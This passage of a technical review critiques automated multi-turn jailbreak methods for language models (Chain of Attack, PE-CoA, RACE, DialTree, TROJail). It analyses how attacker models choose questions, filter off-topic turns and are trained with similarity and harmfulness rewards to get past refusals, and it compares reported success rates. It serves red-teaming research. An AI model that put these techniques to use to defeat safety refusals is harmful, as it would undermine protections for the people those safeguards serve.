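| Ying and colleagues | HarmBench | Six | 19.5% to 53.3% | Language model asked whether the reply was unsafe |
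| Zhang and colleagues | HarmBench | GPT-4o | 44.7% | Agreement of three judges, up to 10 exchanges |

Newer models may be harder to attack, but that can't fully explain Chain of Attack's low success rate. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, ActorAttack had an average success rate of 65.75% and X-Teaming 73.06% on the same models and goals. Chain of Attack did best against Mistral 7B, but even there it succeeded on only 14.29% of the HarmBench goals, compared with 82% for X-Teaming.

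Reported success rates vary partly because the studies used different judges. Ying and colleagues asked their judge whether a reply contained unsafe content, not whether it fulfilled the goal, so it could accept replies that had drifted into a different kind of harm. They measured a 32% success rate for Chain of Attack against Gemma 2 9B on HarmBench, while Xiong and colleagues measured 3.5%. Ying and colleagues' judge accepted 13.8% of Gemma's replies even when they sent the goals directly, with no attack. The choice of goals may also matter, since Ying and colleagues used all 400 HarmBench goals and Xiong and colleagues used 200.

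Replaying conversations on another model can also lower the attack's success rate. In the original paper, conversations that had succeeded against Vicuna also succeeded against GPT-4 13.3% of the time for one set of goals and 34.5% for the other. But replaying explains little of the low rates that Feng and colleagues measured, since Chain of Attack did only slightly better on GPT-4.1-mini, the model with which the conversations were originally held.

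The teams may have run different attacks. Feng and colleagues used their own reconstruction. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yang and others that reuses the name Chain of Attack, so they may have tested a later method. One published summary of the 2024 method swaps the conditions for regenerating a turn and stepping back. One study reported 44.7% on GPT-4o, while another reported 5.8% on smaller models. I think differences in implementation are the most likely main cause of this gap, but none of these studies tested that.

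### The cost of demanding a rise every turn

The rule may also make the attack less effective. A useful conversation can include a turn that briefly moves away from the goal, for example to establish which lamp the chatbot means. Chain of Attack rejects that turn if similarity falls, even if the next question would have led the chatbot to mention the heron.

Each advance also raises the score that the next reply must beat. Suppose the chatbot's second reply repeats the quiz question almost word for word and scores 0.85. The attacker now needs a third reply above 0.85 to advance, so a relevant reply about the lamp that scores 0.80 no longer qualifies. The attacker may then use its remaining tries to rewrite a question that was already good.

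This can be slow. If the three scores came in random order, *S*(*t*) would be the highest in two of the six possible orders, so the attacker would advance a third of the time. It would step back in one order and regenerate in the other three, gaining an average of one turn for every six tries, or about three turns in 20. Real scores aren't random, but small differences between similar replies may be mostly noise, and the previous score is hard to beat because it already came out ahead in an earlier comparison.

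Xiong and colleagues also noticed that the final replies of long successful conversations were less similar to the goal than those of short ones, which they attribute to the extra content that builds up. A long conversation can therefore be working well with a similarity score that would be poor in a short one.

A rise in similarity doesn't guarantee progress either. In Feng and colleagues' reconstruction, which may not have followed the rule faithfully, many conversations still ended in replies that neither refused nor fulfilled the goal.

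### PE-CoA: similarity plus a conversation pattern

In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended Chain of Attack into PE-CoA. They thought the original method explored possible conversations with too little structure, so they gave the attacker five conversation patterns, each divided into stages. In the museum example, an attacker following one of these patterns might ask about the collection, then the lamp, then the bird.

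A language model rates how well each turn fits its stage, from 0 to 1. PE-CoA combines this rating with the similarity between reply and goal:

combined score = λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × fit with the pattern

Nihal and colleagues set λ to 0.7. Their formula applies this weight to similarity, but they call it the weight for the pattern when describing their experiments, so it is unclear whether similarity or the pattern counted for more.

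A good fit can make up for drift whether similarity or fit has the larger weight. Suppose one question fits its stage perfectly but gets a reply about bronzes, with a similarity of 0.6. Another fits poorly, at 0.4, but gets a reply about the bird, with a similarity of 0.8. The first question scores higher under both weightings, by 0.72 to 0.68 when similarity has the larger weight and by 0.88 to 0.52 when fit does.

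The attacker chooses its next move based on both the combined score and whether similarity has risen since the previous reply. It rewrites a turn that fits the pattern but makes little progress, backtracks when scores fall, and can switch patterns if it remains stuck. The attacker uses the pattern to plan the conversation and similarity to check whether the replies are getting closer to the goal.

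The fairest comparison with the original uses the 50 most toxic AdvBench goals, with Vicuna as both attacker and target. CoA-Feedback had succeeded on 60% of them. PE-CoA succeeded on 80% with one pattern and 64% with another. The second pattern gained only two goals over CoA-Feedback, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the pattern.

Nihal and colleagues also list success rates of 96% and 32% for the original method next to their own results on 300 goals. Both figures match the 2024 paper exactly, even though that paper used different goals and a smaller Llama 2 model, so they were probably taken from it rather than measured again. They can't be compared directly with the new results.

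On those 300 goals, the best single pattern's success rate ranged from 36.67% on Claude 3 Haiku to 95.33% on Mistral 7B. The range was 75% to 100% when success with any of the five patterns counted. Nihal and colleagues argue that the patterns find different weaknesses, because the second and third patterns add many successes that the first one missed. But repeating the same pattern would add successes too. On Claude 3 Haiku, the five patterns had success rates from 32.7% to 36.7%. Five independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once for about 89% of goals, more than the 75% observed. A fair test would compare the five patterns with five runs of the best one.

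These experiments compare different patterns, and every version uses the similarity score. They can show that the choice of pattern matters on some models, but not whether the patterns reduce drift or whether similarity still helps when a pattern is used.

### RACE: choosing the question that should reveal most

RACE, Ying and colleagues' attacker, addresses drift before sending each turn. It recasts the goal as a reasoning task and uses a second copy of the target model as the attacker. This copy writes several candidate questions, and a module called gain-guided exploration picks the one with the highest expected information gain.

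Information gain is the amount by which a question reduces uncertainty about the answer to the goal:

gain = *H*(answer | conversation) − *H*(answer | conversation, new question)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the bird on the lamp is equally likely to be a heron, a crane, an owl or an eagle. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the answer to a question shows that the bird has long legs, only the heron and the crane remain, so the entropy falls to 1 bit and the gain is 1 bit. A question about bronze casting leaves all four birds equally likely, so the gain is 0 bits.

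RACE can't calculate information gain for real conversations because there are too many possible answers. Instead, the attacking model rates each question from 0 to 9 for relevance to the goal and for how much new information it should bring, then multiplies the two ratings. A question about bronzes might get 2 × 8 = 16, a repeat of the quiz question 9 × 1 = 9, and a question about the bird's legs 8 × 6 = 48. Multiplying lowers the scores of questions that drift off topic or repeat earlier ones, whereas ranking by similarity alone would favour the repeat. The product only roughly approximates information gain, since multiplying two ratings does not measure a difference in entropy.

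Unlike Chain of Attack, RACE doesn't require each turn to score higher than the last, because it compares candidate questions with one another. The best question in a weak batch may still be off topic, though. The relevance score also applies to the question rather than the reply. If the target answers a good question about the lamp by talking about bronzes, RACE can still move on to the next turn, because it treats a turn as failed mainly when the target refuses. The next batch of questions then has to bring the conversation back to the lamp.

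Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method only looks for the best next question. Like Chain of Attack, it may pass over a turn that seems weak now but would help later in the conversation.

They tested gain-guided selection by removing it and running RACE on 50 AdvBench goals against three open-weight models. Success fell by up to 14 points, or seven goals. It fell by up to 8 points without the module that rehearses questions before sending them, and by up to 12 without the one that revises refused questions. Gain-guided selection therefore seems to help, but its effect on drift is unknown because the judge looked only for unsafe content. The test also removed selection for relevance and for new information together, so the loss of either could explain the drop.

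## Removing off-topic branches during training: DialTree

Chain of Attack and RACE both try to find the best next turn. Another way to limit drift is to write several possible turns and discard any that stray from the goal. Guo and colleagues built this check into the training of their attacker, DialTree, which they introduced in October 2025 and revised in 2026. The idea comes from an earlier single-message attack.

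### Checking messages before sending them

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, described Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an extension of PAIR that develops many versions of a message in parallel. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four new versions of every message it has kept.
2. GPT-4 reads each version and answers yes or no to whether it asks for the same information as the goal. TAP deletes every version that gets a no.
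3. TAP sends the others to the target, and GPT-4 rates the replies from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the attack.
4. If no reply gets a 10, TAP keeps the ten messages with the highest ratings for the next round.

In tests on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 goals, TAP succeeded on 84% of them and sent an average of 22.5 messages per goal. Without the topic check, it succeeded on 72% and sent an average of 55.4. The higher success rate is harder to explain than the savings in messages, since deleting bad messages doesn't create good ones.

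Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic messages can take up all ten places in the next round. This is plausible because GPT-4 has instructions to rate both refusals and irrelevant replies as 1, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily. In the museum example, a message about bronzes could therefore displace a refused message about the lamp that needed only a small change. The 12-point gain amounts to six goals on one target model, so its size is uncertain.

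TAP's check would be too strict for a conversation. TAP would delete an opening question about the quiz because the question does not ask which bird is on the lamp. A multi-turn attacker needs a check that accepts questions leading towards the goal.

### How DialTree grows and prunes a tree

Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B, on 397 example conversations, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a small target model, Llama-3.2-1B. For each goal, the attacker builds a tree of conversations. At every turn it writes four alternatives, each with a private plan and a question for the target. Each alternative starts a new branch, which continues until the target gives a harmful reply or the conversation reaches five turns.

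Three filters keep the tree manageable:

- The format filter removes a branch if the plan or the question is missing.
- The topic filter removes a branch if a classifier finds that the question has left the goal.
- The branch limit keeps at most 32 branches per turn, picked at random from those that pass the other two filters. Without any filters, the tree could grow to 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations.

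Each remaining conversation gets an outcome reward of 1 if the safety classifier HarmAug-Guard gives any reply a harmfulness score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares up to 32 conversations about the same goal. Because many of them share their opening turns, a difference in reward between two branches gives some evidence about the turn where they split.

DialTree uses the tree and its filters only during training. In the tests, it holds one conversation at a time with no filter for off-topic questions, so it must rely on what it learned in training to stay on topic.

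### A topic filter that looks for contradictions

The topic classifier is a natural language inference (NLI) model. Given two texts, it estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). In DialTree, the first text is the goal and the second is the attacker's question. The filter removes a branch if the probabilities of entailment and neutral add up to less than 0.9, or equivalently, if the probability of contradiction is above 0.1.

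This is a strange way to test for drift. Here is how it might treat four questions in the museum example, with invented probabilities:

| Attacker's question | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bird is on the lamp? | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | Keep |
| Which gallery is the lamp in? | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Keep |
| How did Roman workshops cast bronze? | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 | Keep |
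| How can the museum keep the bird secret? | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | Remove |

The question about bronze has drifted from the goal but doesn't contradict it, so by the usual definition it is neutral and passes the filter. In practice, an NLI model might assign unrelated texts a contradiction probability slightly above 0.1, and the filter would then catch some drift. Questions and requests are also harder to label than statements because they are neither true nor false. Someone would have to read a sample of the removed branches to find out what the filter catches.

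Like RACE's relevance score, the classifier doesn't use the target's replies, so DialTree keeps a branch even if the reply has drifted. The classifier's input also leaves out the earlier turns, so it has to classify a follow-up such as "What does it look like?" without the context that shows what "it" refers to.

The paper is inconsistent about when the topic check happens. In the main text, the target replies first, successful conversations are kept, and the filters apply only to the others. In the pseudocode, the topic check comes before the question goes to the target. The order matters when an off-topic question gets a harmful reply, as when the museum chatbot reveals the secret exhibition. The first procedure could reward that conversation, while the second would remove it before the chatbot replies.

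### Removing drift without penalising it

A removed branch gets no reward and has no direct effect on training. In the earlier example, four attempts ended in the heron, a refusal, Roman bronze and gibberish, and GRPO gave the success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the filters remove the bronze and gibberish attempts, the remaining rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages become 1 and −1. The attacker then gets a larger penalty for the refusal and none for drifting. If the filters also removed the refusal, the one remaining reward would equal the mean, and the attacker would learn nothing from this goal.

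DialTree can still learn to stay on topic indirectly, because making successful questions more likely makes all other questions less likely. But an attacker trained without filtering learns in this way too, and is also penalised when it drifts and fails, so it is not obvious that filtering should help.

One possible reason is that a penalty applies to the whole conversation, including any good turns before the drift. Guo and colleagues saw a similar problem with formatting. Penalising failed conversations also penalised the correctly written markers that separate the plan from the question, and the share of malformed outputs rose from almost zero to over 70%. They largely solved this by not penalising the markers in conversations with a negative advantage.

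The filter may also prevent false rewards. HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless inputs in the JailbreakBench benchmark, so it might sometimes reward conversations that have drifted into harmless talk. Removing those conversations before scoring would keep the attacker from learning to repeat them.

The main drawback of a yes-or-no filter is its sharp cutoff. The filter keeps a question with a contradiction probability of 0.09 and removes one with 0.11, although the difference may mean nothing. A graded score, such as the one Feng and colleagues use to train SEMA, can lower the reward as drift increases. An advantage of the filter is that DialTree can't earn a reward just for sounding relevant, because a conversation that passes still needs a harmful reply.

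### How much the topic filter contributes

In its main configuration, DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench goals across 12 target models. On GPT-oss-20B it succeeded on 53.5%, compared with 32% for ActorAttack. In the same tests, TAP succeeded on 20% of goals against GPT-4o. Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 94% for TAP on that model, but with different goals and a different judge.

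To see what the filters contributed, Guo and colleagues trained smaller versions with 200 goals and two alternatives per turn, switching off one or both of the format and topic filters. These are the success rates, with averages added:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| No topic filter | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
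| No format filter | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| Neither filter | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO, no tree | 59.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Fine-tuning only, no reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 58.0% | 50.5% | 53.2% |

Switching off both filters lowers the average by 25 points, but the topic filter accounts for only part of that drop. It adds 6.8 points when the format filter is on and 14.3 when it is off. The format filter adds 10.7 points when the topic filter is on and 18.2 when it is off.

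The two filters may overlap, because a malformed output with a missing or garbled question could also fail the topic check. The topic filter may therefore remove some malformed outputs when the format filter is off. If so, 6.8 points is the better estimate of what the topic filter adds by filtering out drift.

Even that figure could be partly due to chance. Guo and colleagues trained DialTree five times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of its success rate ranged from 3.0 points on GPT-4.1-mini to 10.8 on Grok-4. The filter comparison appears to use one training run per version. For each version, the results in all three columns come from the same trained attacker, so an unusually good or bad run would affect all of them. The 3.5-point difference on Mistral is well within the variation between runs, but the 25-point average drop without either filter is hard to explain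 by chance.

Without either filter, reinforcement learning did not seem to improve the attacker on average. It scored 51.2%, slightly below the 53.2% it had reached from fine-tuning alone. It also did worse than ordinary GRPO, perhaps because branches inherit mistakes from earlier turns. With two alternatives per turn, one bad opening question can spoil 16 of the tree's 32 conversations, whereas in ordinary GRPO it spoils only one because every conversation starts separately.

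TAP's crowding problem probably does not explain these results. Two alternatives over five turns give at most 2⁵ = 32 conversations, which is the branch limit in the main configuration. If the smaller versions used the same limit, off-topic branches could not have crowded out others. Removing them would only have left fewer conversations to learn from, since DialTree doesn't replace removed branches. Having fewer conversations could lower success, as it did on Mistral, where reducing the group from 32 to 8 lowered it from 86.5% to 71.5%, but the benefit of filtering evidently outweighed this loss.

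Refusals and drifted replies both count as failures in all of these figures, so we can't tell whether the attacker trained with the topic filter drifted less often or became better at avoiding refusals.

### Why seven turns did worse than five

Guo and colleagues also varied the depth of the tree from one to seven turns. Success rose on all three target models up to five turns, then fell slightly at seven. They suspect that outcome rewards become too sparse and arrive too late in long conversations, and they suggest trying process rewards.

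*WEIR* (2026), a paper on training agents that act over many turns, likewise argues that a single success-or-failure reward makes it hard to tell decisive steps from routine ones. In longer conversations, each reward covers more turns, though rewards aren't necessarily less frequent, since any harmful reply is rewarded.

The extra turns themselves are unlikely to have hurt the attack. A conversation ends as soon as the attack succeeds, so two more turns should only give it more chances to succeed. If the decline is real, it probably comes from training.

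The branch limit could also explain the decline. A seven-turn tree with two alternatives per turn could produce 128 conversations. With a limit of 32, DialTree would have to start discarding branches at random on turn six, and might lose the most promising ones. This never happens in a five-turn tree. Off-topic replies, which the topic filter doesn't check, also have more time to accumulate in seven turns. Or the decline may just be noise, since it was slight and success rates varied by several points between training runs.

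### The cost of removing a useful detour

Like Chain of Attack's similarity rule, a topic filter can remove questions that would have helped later. DialTree's filter is lenient enough to keep many such questions, but it probably also keeps a good deal of real drift. A stricter filter would remove more drift, but also more of the useful questions.

These mistakes do the most damage early in the conversation. With two alternatives per turn, removing an opening question eliminates up to half the tree, while removing a question on turn five eliminates one conversation. Opening questions are also often the least direct, so a strict filter would be most likely to misjudge them. Errors also compound across turns, so if a filter wrongly removed 10% of useful questions at each turn, a good five-turn conversation would have a 59% chance of surviving (0.9⁵), though the tree might contain another that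 worked.

Wrongly removing a question does less harm than wrongly penalising it, because the attacker doesn't learn to avoid the question. It only misses the chance to learn that the question was useful. Over many rounds of training, though, the attacker can learn only from successes that the filter allowed. If the filter is more likely to keep direct questions, the attacker will ask more of them, which could lead to the premature exposure that He and colleagues found in failed attacks.

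Guo and colleagues compared four safety classifiers before choosing HarmAug-Guard for the reward, but they report no similar test of the topic filter or its 0.9 threshold. They could test both by letting a sample of the rejected branches continue, without training on them, and counting how many reach the goal.

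## Similarity to the goal as a reward at each turn: TROJail

DialTree's topic filter can discard a branch that has left the goal, but it does not identify which turns helped in the conversations it keeps. TROJail, which Xiong and colleagues presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, rewards each turn separately, based partly on how similar the target's reply is to the goal. Unlike Chain of Attack, which used similarity to choose its next move during an attack, TROJail uses it only in training, and the trained attacker writes its turns without checking any score.

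### One score for up to five turns

The attacker in TROJail is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. For each training goal, it holds several conversations with the target. Each conversation ends when a reply succeeds or after five turns. The HarmBench classifier scores the last reply between 0 and 1, and this score is the outcome reward for the whole conversation.

Researchers call such a reward sparse because the attacker makes up to five choices and gets back one number, which doesn't show which choices helped. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes working out which actions deserve credit as a bottleneck for the whole field that gets worse as tasks become more complex. The problem is also worse when successes are rare. In tests by He and colleagues, the same small model succeeded in 29% of attempts before any training,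 so a new attacker has to learn mostly from conversations that failed for different reasons.

Another approach rewards each turn for the harmfulness of its immediate reply, which gives no reward to useful preparatory questions. Siren, an earlier trained attacker, learns in roughly this way. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Siren succeeded on 47.14% of goals, compared with 81.43% for an attacker trained on the outcome reward alone.

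That figure may understate Siren's effectiveness. Against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench goals, Xiong and colleagues measured a 37% success rate for Siren with three attempts per goal, while He and colleagues, using Siren's released model, measured about 61% with one. The two teams used different numbers of goals, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Similarity in successful and failed attacks

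Xiong and colleagues wanted a signal that would show progress before the last turn. They took conversations between Siren and four open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) about goals from three public collections. They measured the cosine similarity between the goal and each reply with MiniLMv2, a small embedding model. Then they averaged the similarities at each turn, separately for successful and failed conversations of various lengths.

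Average similarity rose steadily in the successful conversations but not in the failed ones. The harmfulness score of the replies jumped only at the last turn of a successful attack. Xiong and colleagues concluded that similarity is the more reliable guide to how an unfinished conversation is going.

The jump is partly built into the definition of a conversation, which ends as soon as a reply scores at least 0.9, so no earlier reply in a successful conversation can have scored that high. The finding is still informative because scores could have climbed through 0.3 and 0.6 on the way, and on average they apparently didn't. But this stopping rule makes harmfulness look less useful as a signal than it might be in conversations that continue after a success.

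The rise in similarity is a correlation and could have other causes. A reply that fulfils the goal will usually resemble it, so the end of the rise partly reflects the attack's success. Some models are also easier to attack than others. If Mistral tends to answer questions in specific detail, its conversations will succeed more often and have higher similarity scores, even if similarity contributes nothing to success. Averaging over four models mixes this effect with any real effect of similarity. Refusals could also keep average similarity low in failed conversations that never drifted.

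All of these conversations came from one attacker, Siren, so the pattern might also reflect how Siren approaches a goal. A study by He and colleagues found no strong rise in similarity in another attacker's successful attacks, but it measured the attacker's turns, not the replies. To show that similarity causes success, researchers would have to change how similar an intermediate reply is to the goal, keep the rest of the conversation the same, and check whether the outcome changes.

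Xiong and colleagues did run an experiment like this on refusals. They sorted turns from ActorAttack conversations into six levels, five based on how harmful the direct reply had been and a sixth for turns that the target had refused. They inserted one turn at the start or in the middle of each of 50 other conversations, left the other turns unchanged, and replayed the conversations against Llama-3.1-8B. As the inserted turns became more harmful, the average outcome reward first rose above its original level and then fell well below it.

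This is stronger evidence than the similarity study, although it covers only one target model and 50 conversations. It is also slightly at odds with the idea that every turn should move towards the goal. The inserted turns came from other conversations, so many of them probably had little to do with the goal, yet some raised the outcome reward.

### The two rewards for a turn

The similarity reward for turn *t* in a conversation of *T* turns is:

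similarity reward = (*t* / *T*) × cos(goal, reply at turn *t*)

The fraction rises to 1 at the last turn, so the attacker loses little reward for a loosely related reply early on and more for one later. Unlike Chain of Attack's rule, this formula doesn't require each reply to be more similar to the goal than the one before.

The companion term is 0 if the target refuses, and otherwise equals the harmfulness score of the reply. During training, the target model classifies its own replies as refusals or answers. Xiong and colleagues call this term over-harm penalisation, but a refusal would normally have a harmfulness score near 0 anyway, so the term probably works mainly as a bonus for partly harmful replies. A refusal and a chat about Roman bronzes both earn about 0.

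The process reward for a turn is the sum of the two terms. Its value depends on when the conversation ends. A reply on turn two with a cosine of 0.5 gets a similarity reward of 0.5 if the conversation ends there, but only 0.2 if the conversation continues to turn five.

### From rewards to advantages

Suppose the attacker holds two four-turn conversations with the museum chatbot. Both begin with the quiz and the Roman gallery. One then moves to the lamp and the bird, and the other to the bronzes and metal casting. The cosines below are invented, and the companion term is 0 throughout so that only similarity counts.

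TROJail pools the rewards from all turns of all conversations about the same goal. It subtracts the mean of the pool from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which here are 0.2375 and about 0.202. The process advantage of a turn is the sum of these normalised rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation:

process advantage at turn *t* = Σ (reward at turn *s* − mean) / (standard deviation), for *s* = *t*, …, *T*

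| Conversation | Turn | Subject | Cosine | Reward | Normalised reward | Process advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1 | The quiz | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.93 | 1.86 |
| Successful | 2 | The Roman gallery | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.19 | 2.79 |
| Successful | 3 | The lamp | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.68 | 2.98 |
| Successful | 4 | The bird | 0.7 | 0.70 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Drifting | 1 | The quiz | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.93 | −1.86 |
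| Drifting | 2 | The Roman gallery | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.93 |
| Drifting | 3 | The bronzes | 0.3 | 0.225 | −0.06 | −0.74 |
| Drifting | 4 | Metal casting | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.68 | −0.68 |

For example, the question about the bronzes gets −0.06 − 0.68 = −0.74. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used the same kind of sum for steps in mathematical reasoning. The sum gives a turn credit for what it leads to. The gallery question in the successful conversation has a below-average reward but a process advantage of 2.79, because the replies about the lamp and the bird came after it.

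However, the two identical opening turns receive opposite credit, 1.86 and −1.86, entirely because of later turns. If the attacker used the same opening in many conversations and half of them succeeded, the positive and negative credit would tend to cancel out. With only a few conversations per goal, much of this noise will remain.

The penalties for drifting are also misplaced. The conversation left the goal when the attacker asked about the bronzes, but that turn gets a smaller penalty than the question about the quiz, which did not cause the drift. The factor *t* / *T* keeps early rewards small, and pooling then compares them with the larger rewards of later turns. As a result, the opening turn starts with −0.93 in both conversations.

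These errors have a limited effect, because TROJail multiplies the process advantage by 0.1 before adding it to the outcome advantage:

total advantage = outcome advantage + 0.1 × process advantage

If the outcome rewards are 1 and 0, the outcome advantages are 1 and −1. The turns in the successful conversation then get totals of 1.19, 1.28, 1.30 and 1.23, and those in the drifting one get −1.19, −1.09, −1.07 and −1.07. Training still encourages or discourages a turn based on the outcome, and similarity only affects how strongly.

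Process rewards should be most useful when every attempt fails, because a binary outcome reward would then be 0 for all of them and the attacker would learn nothing from it. TROJail's outcome reward is continuous, however, and GRPO magnifies small differences. If two failures score 0.01 and 0.03, their outcome advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for a failure and a success. The difference in scores may be meaningless, but the similarity reward, with a weight of 0.1, will often be too weak to correct for it.

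### A preference for short conversations

The similarity reward could also encourage the attacker to hurry, which risks premature exposure. If every reply in a two-turn and a five-turn conversation is equally similar to the goal, the factor *t* / *T* averages 0.75 in the short conversation and 0.6 in the long one. When TROJail pools the rewards, the opening turn gets a process advantage of about 0.76 in the short conversation and −0.76 in the long one.

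Xiong and colleagues considered whether TROJail succeeded only because it approached the goal earlier and more aggressively. When they raised the turn limit at test time, TROJail kept improving beyond the five turns used in training and levelled off at about seven or eight. It also stayed ahead of the other attackers they tested and took more turns on harder goals. The attacker can evidently use a longer conversation, but none of these results measures how soon it approaches the goal.

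Summing rewards can also teach a model to collect them without finishing its task. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a reasoning model learned to write only thinking steps, which earned high rewards, and never solved the problem. The paper recommends valuing a step by the lowest reward among the remaining steps. A TROJail attacker might likewise learn to collect similarity rewards without getting an answer, although the outcome reward discourages this.

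### How much similarity added

Xiong and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of the four models, using the 520 AdvBench goals. They tested the attackers on 200 goals from HarmBench, 288 from StrongREJECT and 55 from JailbreakBench, after removing goals that overlapped with the training set. They compared TROJail with the attacker trained on outcomes alone and with one trained using learned process rewards. For the learned rewards, an additional model learns from the final outcomes to estimate the value of each turn, without being told what a good turn looks like.

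These are the success rates with three attempts per goal, averaged over the three test sets:

| Target model | Outcome reward only | Learned process rewards | TROJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.24% | 71.13% | 80.61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.09% | 93.11% | 92.26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.39% | 76.75% | 77.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.00% | 93.71% | 94.28% |
| Average | 81.43% | 83.68% | 86.23% |

TROJail's process rewards raised the average by 4.8 points, and nearly two-thirds of that came from Gemma. The gains on Llama and Qwen were 1.4 and 0.2 points. Xiong and colleagues argue that rewards designed for the task guide the attacker better than learned process rewards, but this comparison depends on Llama. Without it, the two averages would be 88.1% and 87.9%.

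To separate the two terms, Xiong and colleagues trained further versions against Gemma:

| Rewards used | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 70.17% | 62.96% | 63.03% | 65.39% |
| Outcome and similarity | 74.50% | 67.71% | 69.09% | 70.43% |
| Outcome and refusal term | 82.50% | 76.74% | 67.27% | 75.50% |
| All three | 83.83% | 77.31% | 72.12% | 77.75% |

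The similarity term added 5.0 points on its own and 2.3 on top of the refusal term. The refusal term added 10.1 points on its own and 7.3 on top of the similarity term. The two terms overlap, perhaps because a partly harmful reply is often also on topic.

The 2.3 points may overstate the benefit of adding similarity to the refusal term, because the average gives each test set the same weight and the largest gain was on JailbreakBench, which has only 55 goals. If every goal counted equally, the gain would be about 1.3 points. Each version also appears to come from a single training run, and success rates in the DialTree experiments varied by several points between runs. So on the model where process rewards helped most, similarity seems to have helped somewhat by itself, but the gain from adding it to the refusal term could easily be noise. He and colleagues got less favourable results in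 a retest without Gemma, with 69.97% for TROJail and 72.37% for outcome reward alone, using one attempt per goal.

As with DialTree, the success rates don't show whether the attacker drifted less or just avoided more refusals. The closest thing to a measurement of drift is a test in which Xiong and colleagues scored attacks on Llama with several judges. These included Qwen3Guard, which checks only for harmful content, and GPT-5.1, one of the general-purpose models they used to check the results. A large gap between these two judges' scores may mean that many replies were harmful but didn't fulfill the goal.

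| Attacker | Qwen3Guard | GPT-5.1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 91.5% | 48.5% | 43.0 |
| X-Teaming | 95.5% | 68.5% | 27.0 |
| MTSA | 82.5% | 57.5% | 25.0 |
| TROJail | 99.5% | 82.5% | 17.0 |

TROJail has the smallest gap, which is consistent with it drifting less into other kinds of harm. But the comparison doesn't include the attacker trained on outcomes alone, and TROJail's outcome reward comes from a classifier that already checks replies against the goal. That check could have produced the smaller gap even without the similarity reward.

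### Changing the embedding model or the judge

Xiong and colleagues also retrained TROJail against Llama with other components. They replaced the embedding model, the way of comparing two embeddings, or the classifier that supplies the harmfulness scores during training. The HarmBench classifier judged the results in every case. The averages over the three test sets were:

| Version of TROJail | Average success rate |
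|---|---|
| Default (MiniLMv2, cosine, HarmBench classifier) | 80.61% |
| Embedding model: MPNet | 84.10% |
| Embedding model: RoBERTa-large | 83.73% |
| Comparison: Euclidean distance | 82.20% |
| Comparison: unnormalised dot product | 71.32% |
| Training classifier: Llama Guard 3 | 68.52% |
| Training classifier: ShieldGemma-2B | 35.96% |

Both alternative embedding models did better than the default. They may measure relatedness more accurately, or the differences of about three points may be ordinary variation between training runs.

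The dot product did much worse, ending 7.9 points below the attacker trained with no process rewards. Unlike the cosine, it depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a reply can score higher without being closer to the goal in meaning. If that explains the drop, a badly scaled similarity reward can be worse than none, even at a weight of 0.1.

The choice of training classifier mattered most. Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower results with Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma to these models' smaller size. Drift could be another reason, at least for Llama Guard, which doesn't check whether harmful content matches the goal. Only the similarity reward would then keep the attacker on topic. The 12-point drop suggests that this reward is too weak to replace a judge that is given the goal.

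### Whether the attacks become too alike

Rewarding an attacker for staying close to the goal might lead it to ask nearly the same questions every time, so a safety team would keep finding the same weakness. To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues added a small bonus for randomness during training. They measured variety by comparing the attacker's turns at the same stage of different conversations about one goal. The score is half the average cosine distance, (1 − cosine) / 2, so identical turns would score 0.

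On HarmBench goals with Mistral as the target, TROJail scored 0.201 for diversity. This is about the same as Jailbreak-R1 (0.199), a single-message attacker trained for diversity, but lower than ActorAttack (0.237) and X-Teaming (0.238). Adding an explicit diversity reward raised TROJail's score to 0.248 and barely changed its success rate (93.83% to 93.00%). On StrongREJECT goals, the reward increased both diversity and success rate.

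It seems possible, then, to make the attacks more varied without losing effectiveness, at least against an easy target. But an attacker that drifts in a different direction each time also scores high on variety, so ActorAttack's score may partly reflect drift. The comparison also leaves out the attacker trained on outcomes alone, so we can't tell from it whether the similarity reward made TROJail's attacks more alike.

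### A later attacker with no similarity reward

*MJ* (Park, Park et al., 2026) trains an attacker with a separate reward for each turn but no similarity term. A safety classifier scores every reply, and a turn's credit depends on the score of its own reply and the scores of later ones. MJ compares each turn only with turns at the same stage of other conversations, so it avoids penalizing opening questions for coming early, as TROJail tends to do. Every conversation also runs for the full five turns, so the harmfulness score can be informative before the last turn.

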